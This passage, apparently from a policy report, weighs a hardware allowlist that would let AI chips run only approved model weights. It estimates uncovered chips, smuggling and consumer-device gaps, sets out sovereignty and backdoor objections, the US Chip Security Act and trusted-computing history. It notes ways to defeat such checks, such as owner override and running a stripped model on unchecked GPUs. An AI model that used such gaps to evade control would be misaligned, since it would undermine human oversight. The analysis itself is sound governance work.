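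On a guarded cluster, a researcher could study the stripped Heron but not take a copy away. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a similar system, built to protect population records. It had no internet access, researchers needed approval to move code and results in or out, and they could connect only from the European Economic Area and a few other countries. Three teams used its GPUs, and one of them failed to produce a valid entry, mainly because of complications with the system. GPU use totaled about 1,200 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 4,800 GPU-hours.

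Neither model study could have run inside the cluster unchanged. Minder and colleagues' agent used GPT-5 and the AuditBench investigator used Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which run on other companies' servers. The host would have to open a monitored connection to those servers or provide a capable model inside the cluster.

Remote access could especially help poorer countries, because most have no GPUs to rent locally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered GPUs. But a cluster with entry rules like those for population records would exclude most of the countries that needed it. For now, researchers in poorer countries can download a small model and adapt it on whatever hardware they have, and an exemption for small models would let them continue.

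The effect of that exemption depends on where the limit is set. If it covered models with fewer than 5 billion weights, 51 of the 70 sets in Minder and colleagues' study would need no signature. The other 19, including all six misaligned models, would still need one. A limit of 10 billion would exempt 64 of the 70, including those six, and would also exempt the 8-billion-weight Heron.

### Whether the costs fall mainly on the most capable models

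Supporters can reply that an authority need only control the most capable models, so most research would be exempt. This is largely right for Minder and colleagues' study. Their models had between 1 and 32 billion weights and were well behind the leading systems of 2025, and teaching a model false facts about baking cakes doesn't make it more dangerous. A threshold based on capability could have exempted all 70 sets of weights. AuditBench's 70-billion-weight models would probably have been exempt too.

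But a fixed threshold would cover more research each year. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported a UK government institute's estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the authority had set its threshold that month at the level of the best closed models, and the gap stayed the same, the best open models would reach it between December 2026 and March 2027. The smaller models that most academics use would reach it later. The authority could keep raising the threshold, but then it would exempt models it had once considered too dangerous to run without approval.

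Research on weaker models can only partly replace research on more capable ones. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that their tools may perform differently on other models. Researchers therefore have to repeat important tests on more capable models, where the allowlist would apply. Losing this research would also affect closed models, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says their developers often adopt safeguards that others first developed on open models.

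Guarded clusters make the most sense for these capable models, because relatively few people need to study them and the danger may justify the delays. Small models could be exempt. The hardest cases are models like Heron, which are small enough for a student to study on one GPU but which supporters of an allowlist still want to control.

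## Chips the rule would not reach

Premise 6 is that the rule would cover enough chips. Whether that is true depends on how much hardware without the check exists, who owns it and how long it lasts. Such accelerators, gaming computers and phones will run any model that fits in their memory.

Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is misleading. The database *AI Chip Sales*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion considers only theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but memory, software and the links between chips also affect how fast a model runs.

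### Accelerators already installed

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming installation takes three months, roughly 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI expected the total to double or triple in 2026, which would bring it to 40 to 60 million. The calculations below use 50 million.

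A firmware update might add the check to many of these chips if their owners cooperated. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features his monitoring scheme needed, and he warned that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. There are now millions of AI chips.

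A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which helps. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If the five kept that share and updated all their chips, 14.5 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents would still lack the check. An agreement with the leading AI developers would reach less, because the five developers with the most computing power probably used under half of the world's total. The rest probably includes computing power used by smaller developers, services that run open-weight models, and social media recommendation systems.

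### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

Suppose instead that nobody updates an old chip, but every accelerator sold after a certain date enforces the allowlist. If the total computing power in use multiplies by g each year, and a fraction r of the old chips retires each year, then after t years

share covered = 1 − ((1 − r) / g)ᵗ.

Coverage depends mostly on g, the annual growth factor of total computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a tenth of the old chips retire each year, coverage after one year is 1 − 0.9/2.6, or about 65 per cent.

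Some other estimates of growth are higher and some are lower. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical cases in which growth slows.

| Growth in total computing power | Covered after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
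|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 73% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 65% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 2.25-fold a year | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 2.6-fold at first, then 2.2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 40% | 78% | 92% |

These figures assume that every manufacturer takes part from the first day, that nobody bypasses the check, and that only dedicated AI accelerators count. The retirement rate is a guess, but it makes little difference. With no retirements, the second row would be 62, 94 and 99.2 per cent. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals because it expects their effect to be small.

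The rows with slower growth are more believable over five years. Growth of 2.6-fold a year would multiply the stock by 119 in that time, and Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and might not keep growing rapidly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even so, coverage passes 90 per cent within three years in every row except the last.

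Coverage would rise faster if it were measured by how much work the chips can do when running models. Li found that this capacity, measured as the number of requests chips could serve at once while models worked through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. At that rate, new chips would provide 80 per cent of the capacity after one year. But the rate probably won't last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026) explains that in Epoch AI's model one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight H200s, but the next generation is only about a 2.2-fold improvement on the GB300. In a test with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 also ran at only about half the speed Epoch AI had calculated.

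Even if the rule covers a high percentage of hardware, it can miss many chips, because faster growth reduces the old chips' share of the total but not their number. In the second row, old chips make up only 0.5 per cent of the total after five years, but 59 per cent of the original 50 million H100-equivalents, or 29.5 million, are still working. A single H100 is enough to run Heron.

Delay also adds to the number of chips without the check. The five years start when the first enforcing chips go on sale, and the shortest development time Ansari cites is 18 months. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the 50 million H100-equivalents without the check would grow to 210 million in that time.

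### Makers outside the scheme

If only Nvidia took part, as in the proposal to put the check in CUDA, coverage would level off well below 100 per cent. Epoch AI estimated in its September 2026 report on Huawei that Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or an average of 5.75 million a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. If these two were the only makers and their shares held steady, an Nvidia-only rule would apply to about 74 per cent of new computing power. With 2.6-fold growth, coverage would be 49 per cent after one year, 71 per cent after three and 74 per cent after five, with almost no increase after that.

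Amazon and AMD also make AI chips, and AMD sells its chips to anyone. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon has about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American companies, so a single US law could apply to all four. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

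Huawei is the main chipmaker that such a law would miss. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's production is limited mostly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor. If it had to use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

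That is a small share of the world's computing power, but Huawei's chips don't need to match Nvidia's to run a small model. The Ascend 950PR has 128 GB of memory, eight times the size of Heron's file, and can read it at 1.6 terabytes a second. Generating a token means reading all of Heron's weights once, so the chip could produce up to 100 tokens a second for one user. Huawei's chips would stay outside the scheme until the company and the Chinese government agreed to join.

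### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed gives some idea of how many chips could escape a new rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power.

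Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press reports said had left legal supply chains, then adjusted for undetected cases. The alleged cases range from a college student with six chips to a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch also multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each was likely to sell. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Both methods depend heavily on guesses about undetected trade, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring.

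Other evidence suggests the trade is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled them into much larger contracts.

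Smuggling would do less damage to an allowlist than to an export ban, because a smuggled chip that has the check still has it after crossing the border. If the chip also needs a new list of revoked approvals every 30 days, its new owner has to keep getting those lists. Smugglers would therefore deal in old accelerators, chips from makers outside the scheme, and any unlocked chips that a government had allowed for research. An authority would have to find these chips before it could retrofit them, and a law requiring new chips to report their location wouldn't help it do so.

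### Gaming cards, phones and ordinary computers

Epoch AI's totals leave out consumer hardware, which is far more widespread. Billions of phones are in use, and manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards for desktop computers every year. On paper, an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card from 2022, performs about a third as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. It would take 60 million of these cards to match the computing power of all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025. Most gaming cards are weaker, and their owners use them for other things, but a person needs only one card to run Heron.

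Laptops and phones don't need a separate accelerator to run a small model. At 4 bits per weight, Heron takes up about 4 GB, which fits in the memory of many phones. A phone that reads 60 GB a second from memory could produce at most 15 tokens a second. A CPU can do the same arithmetic in any ordinary program, and it is even less able than a GPU to tell a model's weights from other data.

| Hardware | Firmware update | Retrofit | Replacement |
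|---|---|---|---|
| Installed accelerators | Possible for some chips if owners install it | Possible in data centres that cooperate | New chips dominate within a few years, but old ones still work |
| Gaming cards | Possible in principle, but owners could decline it | Impractical in millions of homes | Slow, and owners can resell old cards |
| Phones and laptops | Could restrict built-in AI processors, but not ordinary programs | Impractical | Would also need limits on ordinary programs |
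| General-purpose CPUs | Can't reliably recognise a model | Impractical | Would need approval for all software |
| Smuggled accelerators | Users would refuse it | Authorities can't find the chips | Newly smuggled chips could carry the check |
| Accelerators from other makers | Only the maker can sign it | Possible if owners cooperate | No help until the maker joins |

Covering CPUs would take something like Russell's type B machine, which refuses all unapproved software, and would affect everyone who owns a computer.

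The largest open models are harder to run at home. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up

10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it would take 21 of them to hold Kimi K2's weights. A server with enough ordinary memory could also hold them, but it would be slow. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights, or 16 GB, for each token. If the server's CPU can read 200 GB a second from memory, it can produce at most 12.5 tokens a second. At half that speed, it would still produce 540,000 tokens a day, the length of several long books.

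### One copy or many fast ones

Shavit left personal computers out of his scheme because enforcing rules on all of them would mean policing how individuals use their own machines, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He proposed monitoring large training runs instead, because these need many specialised chips with fast connections between them. He accepted that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, others can copy its weights undetected and run them on consumer GPUs, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one.

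This exemption makes sense for a rule about training, since a gaming card contributes very little to a run that needs thousands of accelerators. It fits an allowlist less well, because supporters want the allowlist mainly for models whose weights are already public, a problem Shavit set aside as beyond the scope of his work. If the allowlist also exempts consumer hardware, anyone with a suitable card can run the stripped version of Heron.

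Scher and Thiergart also concentrate on AI chips, and suggest separating them from other chips much as US export controls do. But they note that many policies would require monitoring every running copy of a model, which is difficult because it requires knowing where all the copies are. No plausible authority could do this for a model that runs on a gaming card. A less demanding aim would be to keep the model out of data centres and accept that some people will run it slowly elsewhere.

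A rule that missed some chips would, like slowing down unapproved code, help more against harms that need many copies of a model than against those that need one. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1,000 pays for 333 hours, so someone with a single uncovered GPU could develop such an attack in about two weeks, even if the rule covered 99.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The attack could then work against many people who hadn't yet updated their browser, and Firefox has more than 200 million users.

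A fraud that needs a separate live conversation with each victim is different. Suppose a criminal group wants Heron to talk to a million people at once, at 10 tokens a second each. If one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second, the group needs

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 5,000 = 2,000 GPUs.

Renting the GPUs would become difficult once most data centres enforced the allowlist. Buying 2,000 old ones at $10,000 each would cost $20 million, and running them would take about as much electricity as a small town uses. A person with one GPU could still talk to 500 people at a time, so the rule would limit the size of the fraud without ending it. In this case, raising coverage from 65 to 95 per cent could make a real difference, because uncovered GPUs would become scarcer and more expensive.

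Speed can matter too, even when only one copy is running. A group trying to break into a network before its defenders notice may have only hours. At 6 tokens a second, Kimi K2 would take more than 46 hours to write a million tokens. A data-centre system could write them much faster and try many approaches at once.

The argument from scale and speed is strongest for models too large to fit on one consumer card. To run Kimi K2 quickly, someone would need to connect many cards, and slow connections between homes would limit the speed. Heron fits on a single card, so 2,000 people could each run a copy without connecting their computers. Scher and Thiergart list improvements in algorithms among the main difficulties for verification, and these improvements also let developers make a model of a given size more capable. If a later model the size of Heron can do what Kimi K2 does today, people could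 run it quickly on hardware that the rule was never meant to cover.

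## Objections from states and owners who do not control the keys

Even the chips the rule could cover would need willing buyers. Premise 7 is that states and owners would accept chips that can block their commands, although most would have no say in what is blocked. Governments without a signing key may fear that another country could switch off or censor their AI, and that the check could be a security hole or hide one. Private owners may object even if they trust the signers, because they think a lawfully bought machine should run whatever its owner chooses.

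### Power over another country's AI

Suppose a country's tax office uses a model called Heron to answer questions from the public, and a foreign authority signs the allowlist. The authority could stop the service within 30 days by revoking Heron. It could also refuse to sign Heron's successors. That refusal would leave the existing service running, but the country's AI would fall further behind every year.

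The authority may be able to shut down one country's chips and leave the rest running, depending on how the chips renew their lists. If every chip accepts the same signed list, a country that the authority cuts off can get a copy from someone abroad. But if each chip has to send a fresh random number and wait for a reply, the authority can choose which chips to answer. A common list would therefore be harder to use against one country, although the authority could still hurt that country by revoking a model that few others use, such as one trained for its language.

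Most countries already depend on foreign AI. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A country that can't train a large model can still download one, adapt it and run it on its own servers. If its chips ran only models on an allowlist signed abroad, it would need foreign approval even for this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* still favours attestation built into chips, provided an international body oversees it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material.

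Companies have cut off foreign customers for political reasons before. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services in India. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The owner of a disabled chip might have no such remedy if the signing authority were outside the jurisdiction of local courts.

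Governments can also use an approval system to censor. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' staff. Android users could still install the app from other sources, but iPhone users generally could not, because their phones accepted only software that Apple had approved. An authority that approves AI models would face similar pressure. China's rules for public AI services already require output to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese authority might refuse to sign a model that gave uncensored answers about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

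### A security hole, or a place to hide one

The check would also give attackers a new target, the revocation key. Someone who gained control of it could withdraw every approved model at once, leaving tax offices and hospitals without their AI.

A government may also suspect that the check does more than its documentation describes. Firmware that reads the weights to hash them could, in principle, also contain a backdoor, a hidden means of access that copies the weights or users' prompts. A defence ministry would want to inspect the circuit plans for a backdoor added by the designers and compare finished chips with the plans to find one added at the factory, but the manufacturer keeps all the plans and most of the firmware secret.

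Nvidia has made a version of this argument, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority obtain the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the officials' access, and the government later gave up on the chip.

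The comparison with Clipper is a fair warning about complexity and central keys, but it fits an allowlist less well because an allowlist would be public. Nvidia's statement condemned "secret" backdoors, whereas owners would know that an allowlist chip could refuse a model. Nvidia already holds keys that control which firmware its chips accept, so a foreign government that buys an H100 already trusts the company a great deal. An allowlist would add a power to refuse particular models and give a government a reason to demand that this power be used.

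### China and the H20

China acted on these fears before any such mechanism was in force. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

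Chinese purchasing policy then turned against Nvidia. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the more powerful H200 under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

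It is unclear how much the alleged backdoors influenced these decisions, because China also wants its companies to buy from Huawei, and a security warning helps with that. But if a rumour of remote control could give Beijing grounds to discourage purchases, chips openly advertised as able to refuse models would give it stronger grounds.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese regulator's suspicion came partly from the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. The bill concerns where exported chips are and does not address which models they run.

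*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques feasible when the law takes effect. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists company attestations and location signals among the other options.

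A separate rule would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but it would have two years to assess them and up to two more to act. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The 2025 version set shorter deadlines, including 180 days instead of a year for the first mechanisms. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before an inspection.

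On 5 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already objected in July, when Congress moved to include the three measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

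In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the claim rests on Foster's account alone.

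Nvidia's own conduct makes that account more believable. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Nvidia introduced software that tracks the location of data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia said the software had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, under 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Washington research centre, that such location checks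 are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring warehouses apart.

Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. This would be closer to the off-switch proposals than to an allowlist.

| Measure | What somebody must establish | If the check fails | Heron without safeguards |
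|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Nobody has diverted the chip | A report goes to the Commerce Department | Runs |
| Foster's planned bill | The GPU has an operating licence | The chip can't connect | Runs on a licensed GPU |
| Weight allowlist | The authority has approved the weights | The chip refuses the model | Does not run |

The dispute gives no evidence that Nvidia could build a workable allowlist, because a chip can answer a location challenge without examining the data in its memory. But the dispute is a reason to treat an industry group's claims of infeasibility with some caution, and it shows that a chipmaker's position can change when Congress and the public are watching.

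A mandate for location checks also gives some support to the fear that controls will grow, because it could put better-protected identity keys and signed reports into every exported chip, and an allowlist would need both. Foster was already planning operating licences while the tracking bill was still pending. Going on to approve models would still be a large step, because somebody would have to decide which models are acceptable. But a foreign buyer can reasonably doubt that a tracking requirement will stay the same for the life of the chip.

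### What an owner may run

Owners raised similar objections two decades ago, when the computer industry began promoting what it called trusted computing. An alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM planned to put a security chip in PCs to store keys and record which software had started. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a related design that would run programs in a protected part of the machine and let remote parties verify that nobody had altered the programs.

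Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that software companies and governments could use such machines to lock in customers and remotely make documents unreadable. He noted that in security engineering, a trusted component is one that can break your security if it fails, so the label did not mean the machines were safe. He joked that a future American president might have one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off its PCs. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" because somebody other than the user would control the machine. He also warned that programs could download new rules and impose them automatically, much as an allowlist chip would load each new list of revoked models.

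The defenders answered that the critics had misunderstood the hardware. David Safford of IBM replied in 2002 that the security chip in IBM's computers only stored keys and measurements. He said it was a poor tool for enforcing copyright because it could not stop any program from running, its owner could turn it off, and IBM had not designed it to resist physical attack by the owner. He was right about that chip, but an allowlist would need hardware that can stop programs, that its owner cannot turn off, and that resists the owner's attacks.

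In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed most of the new security features, including protected memory and encrypted storage, but objected to attestation. An owner can use it to detect that an intruder has altered a program, but a bank can also use it to refuse to serve people whose browser it doesn't like. Without attestation, a user can make one browser identify itself as another, and Schoen thought outsiders' uncertainty about a user's software usually protected competition.

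Schoen proposed a remedy called owner override, which would let an owner who was physically at the machine make it report different software from what was really running. Only the owner could do this, so a remote intruder could not use it to hide. A bank could still trust a report if the owner wanted it to, but it could no longer use attestation to dictate what software the owner ran. Schoen accepted that attestation would then work less well for some purposes, such as preventing cheating in online games.

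Owner override would defeat an allowlist. The owner of a GPU could run the stripped version of Heron and send an inspector a valid report that the approved version was running. An override that only turned off the chip's refusal to run unapproved models would do less damage. The chip would run any model but always report truthfully which one, or at least report that its owner had unlocked it. Many Android phones work roughly like this. A cloud customer or treaty inspector could then insist on locked chips, and the hospital could check that nobody had altered its copy of Heron. But people who never have to report to anyone could still run the stripped version, and supporters want the refusal mainly to stop them.

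The industry never put owner override in the standard for its security chips. When Microsoft introduced Secure Boot with Windows 8 in 2012, however, its certification rules required makers of x86 PCs to let a physically present owner turn it off or add other keys. On Arm devices, the rules forbade turning it off. A similar choice on accelerators would respect their owners, but it would also let any owner run a model the chip would otherwise refuse.

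Owning a machine does not always include the right to do anything with it. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, using detection technology that a group of central banks developed, and few people object. But these copiers use a narrow blocklist and copy every other document, whereas a copier with an allowlist would copy only documents that somebody had already approved. Supporters of allowlists on AI chips therefore need a stronger justification, which depends on how dangerous an unapproved model is.

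### Opening the design and inspecting the chip

A government that suspects a backdoor might accept a check whose design it could read. Gloria Z points to existing open designs for security chips, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some such designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft founded Caliptra to provide a root of trust for data-centre chips. Gloria Z also observes that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as encryption methods did.

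These open designs cover the small part of a chip that starts and identifies it, not the accelerator around it. A backdoor elsewhere on the chip might reach the weights or prompts without touching the open component. Publishing the whole design of an Nvidia GPU would expose trade secrets, and a buyer would still need to verify that the factory had followed the design.

Inspectors can check a chip against its plans by removing its layers and photographing them under an electron microscope. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tried this on four chips in which some of the team had secretly planned small changes. The others found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, which used a 28-nanometre process. This is encouraging for older and simpler chips, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses a much finer process,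 so the result does little to answer Cankaya's warning about nearly invisible sabotage.

This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so two states would have to test a sample. If 1 per cent of the chips in a shipment were altered, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $9 million, which two large governments could afford. But having an altered chip in the sample would help only if the inspectors recognised the alteration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists how to match a scanned layout to a published hardware description as a problem that still needs research.

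The United States would also have to trust reports signed by Huawei's chips, just as China would have to trust checks on chips designed by American companies. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers based in one country, and considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using it for AI governance. She adds that even if an auditor had access to a factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

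### Sharing control and narrowing the rule

If the signers use a threshold signature, no single state can approve or revoke a model. This is much less reassuring to a country that holds no key than to one that does, because the signers may share an interest in keeping newcomers out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and India has refused to join partly because it considers that division discriminatory. More than 180 other countries joined without that status, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and some security. An AI authority could similarly offer countries without keys access to chips and approved models.

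Shared signatures also give little protection if one country's manufacturer can still change the firmware alone.

A rule that covered only very large clusters, as in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would exempt nearly all private owners. It would also exempt the tax office if its service ran on a few servers, but it would miss Heron running without safeguards on the same number of chips. The owner's objection is strongest for a gaming card at home, but exempting that card opens one of the gaps that make chips outside the scheme a problem.

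Some agreements could avoid giving accelerators the ability to block any workload. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes separate devices that states could attach to existing data centres to monitor power use or, as in Cankaya's system, network traffic. Both states would examine these devices, which could be much simpler than a GPU, and neither would have to trust the GPU.

These monitoring devices are probably the most acceptable option for rival states, because a host country could disconnect them and keep its AI running. The other side would notice and could respond, but it could not turn the AI off. However, the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the accelerator, and nobody has thoroughly tested the full system. Like other monitoring, the devices would also do little about one person with a private GPU.

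### Whoever controls the list

Even if every chip worked perfectly and no foreign power were involved, whoever controlled the list could decide which companies may sell AI, which political views an approved model may express and which laboratories may test a new idea. A government could approve only models from firms that did it favours. It could also exempt its own chips, so that its army or secret police could use models that nobody else could run. As AI does more of the work in companies, ministries and armies, control of the list would become unusually valuable, and those who held it would have good reason to keep it.

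*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recognises the risk and advises caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. It suggests, for instance, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Gloria Z points out that outsiders could use the same attestation to check whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance. That would be a safeguard if the government had to submit its own chips to the check, but the agencies most likely to abuse AI are also the most likely to claim a national security exemption.

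Supporters can reply that leaving AI uncontrolled would also concentrate power, since a few companies already own most of the computing capacity and train the best models. Open-weight models offset some of that advantage, but an allowlist would restrict them too, so it could weaken a check on those companies unless approval were quick, cheap and open to their rivals.

### Buyers who might agree anyway

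Some buyers would accept a restriction they disliked to get the chips. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced semiconductors to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin the rules were another hurdle for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval.

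Unlike countries with no other supplier, China could buy chips from Huawei without an American check, though far fewer of them. An allowlist might therefore spread among countries without that option, and their governments might accept it as they accept other terms of trade. Each new supplier would give them less reason to accept it, and governments that had agreed only because they had no alternative would have a strong reason to fund one.
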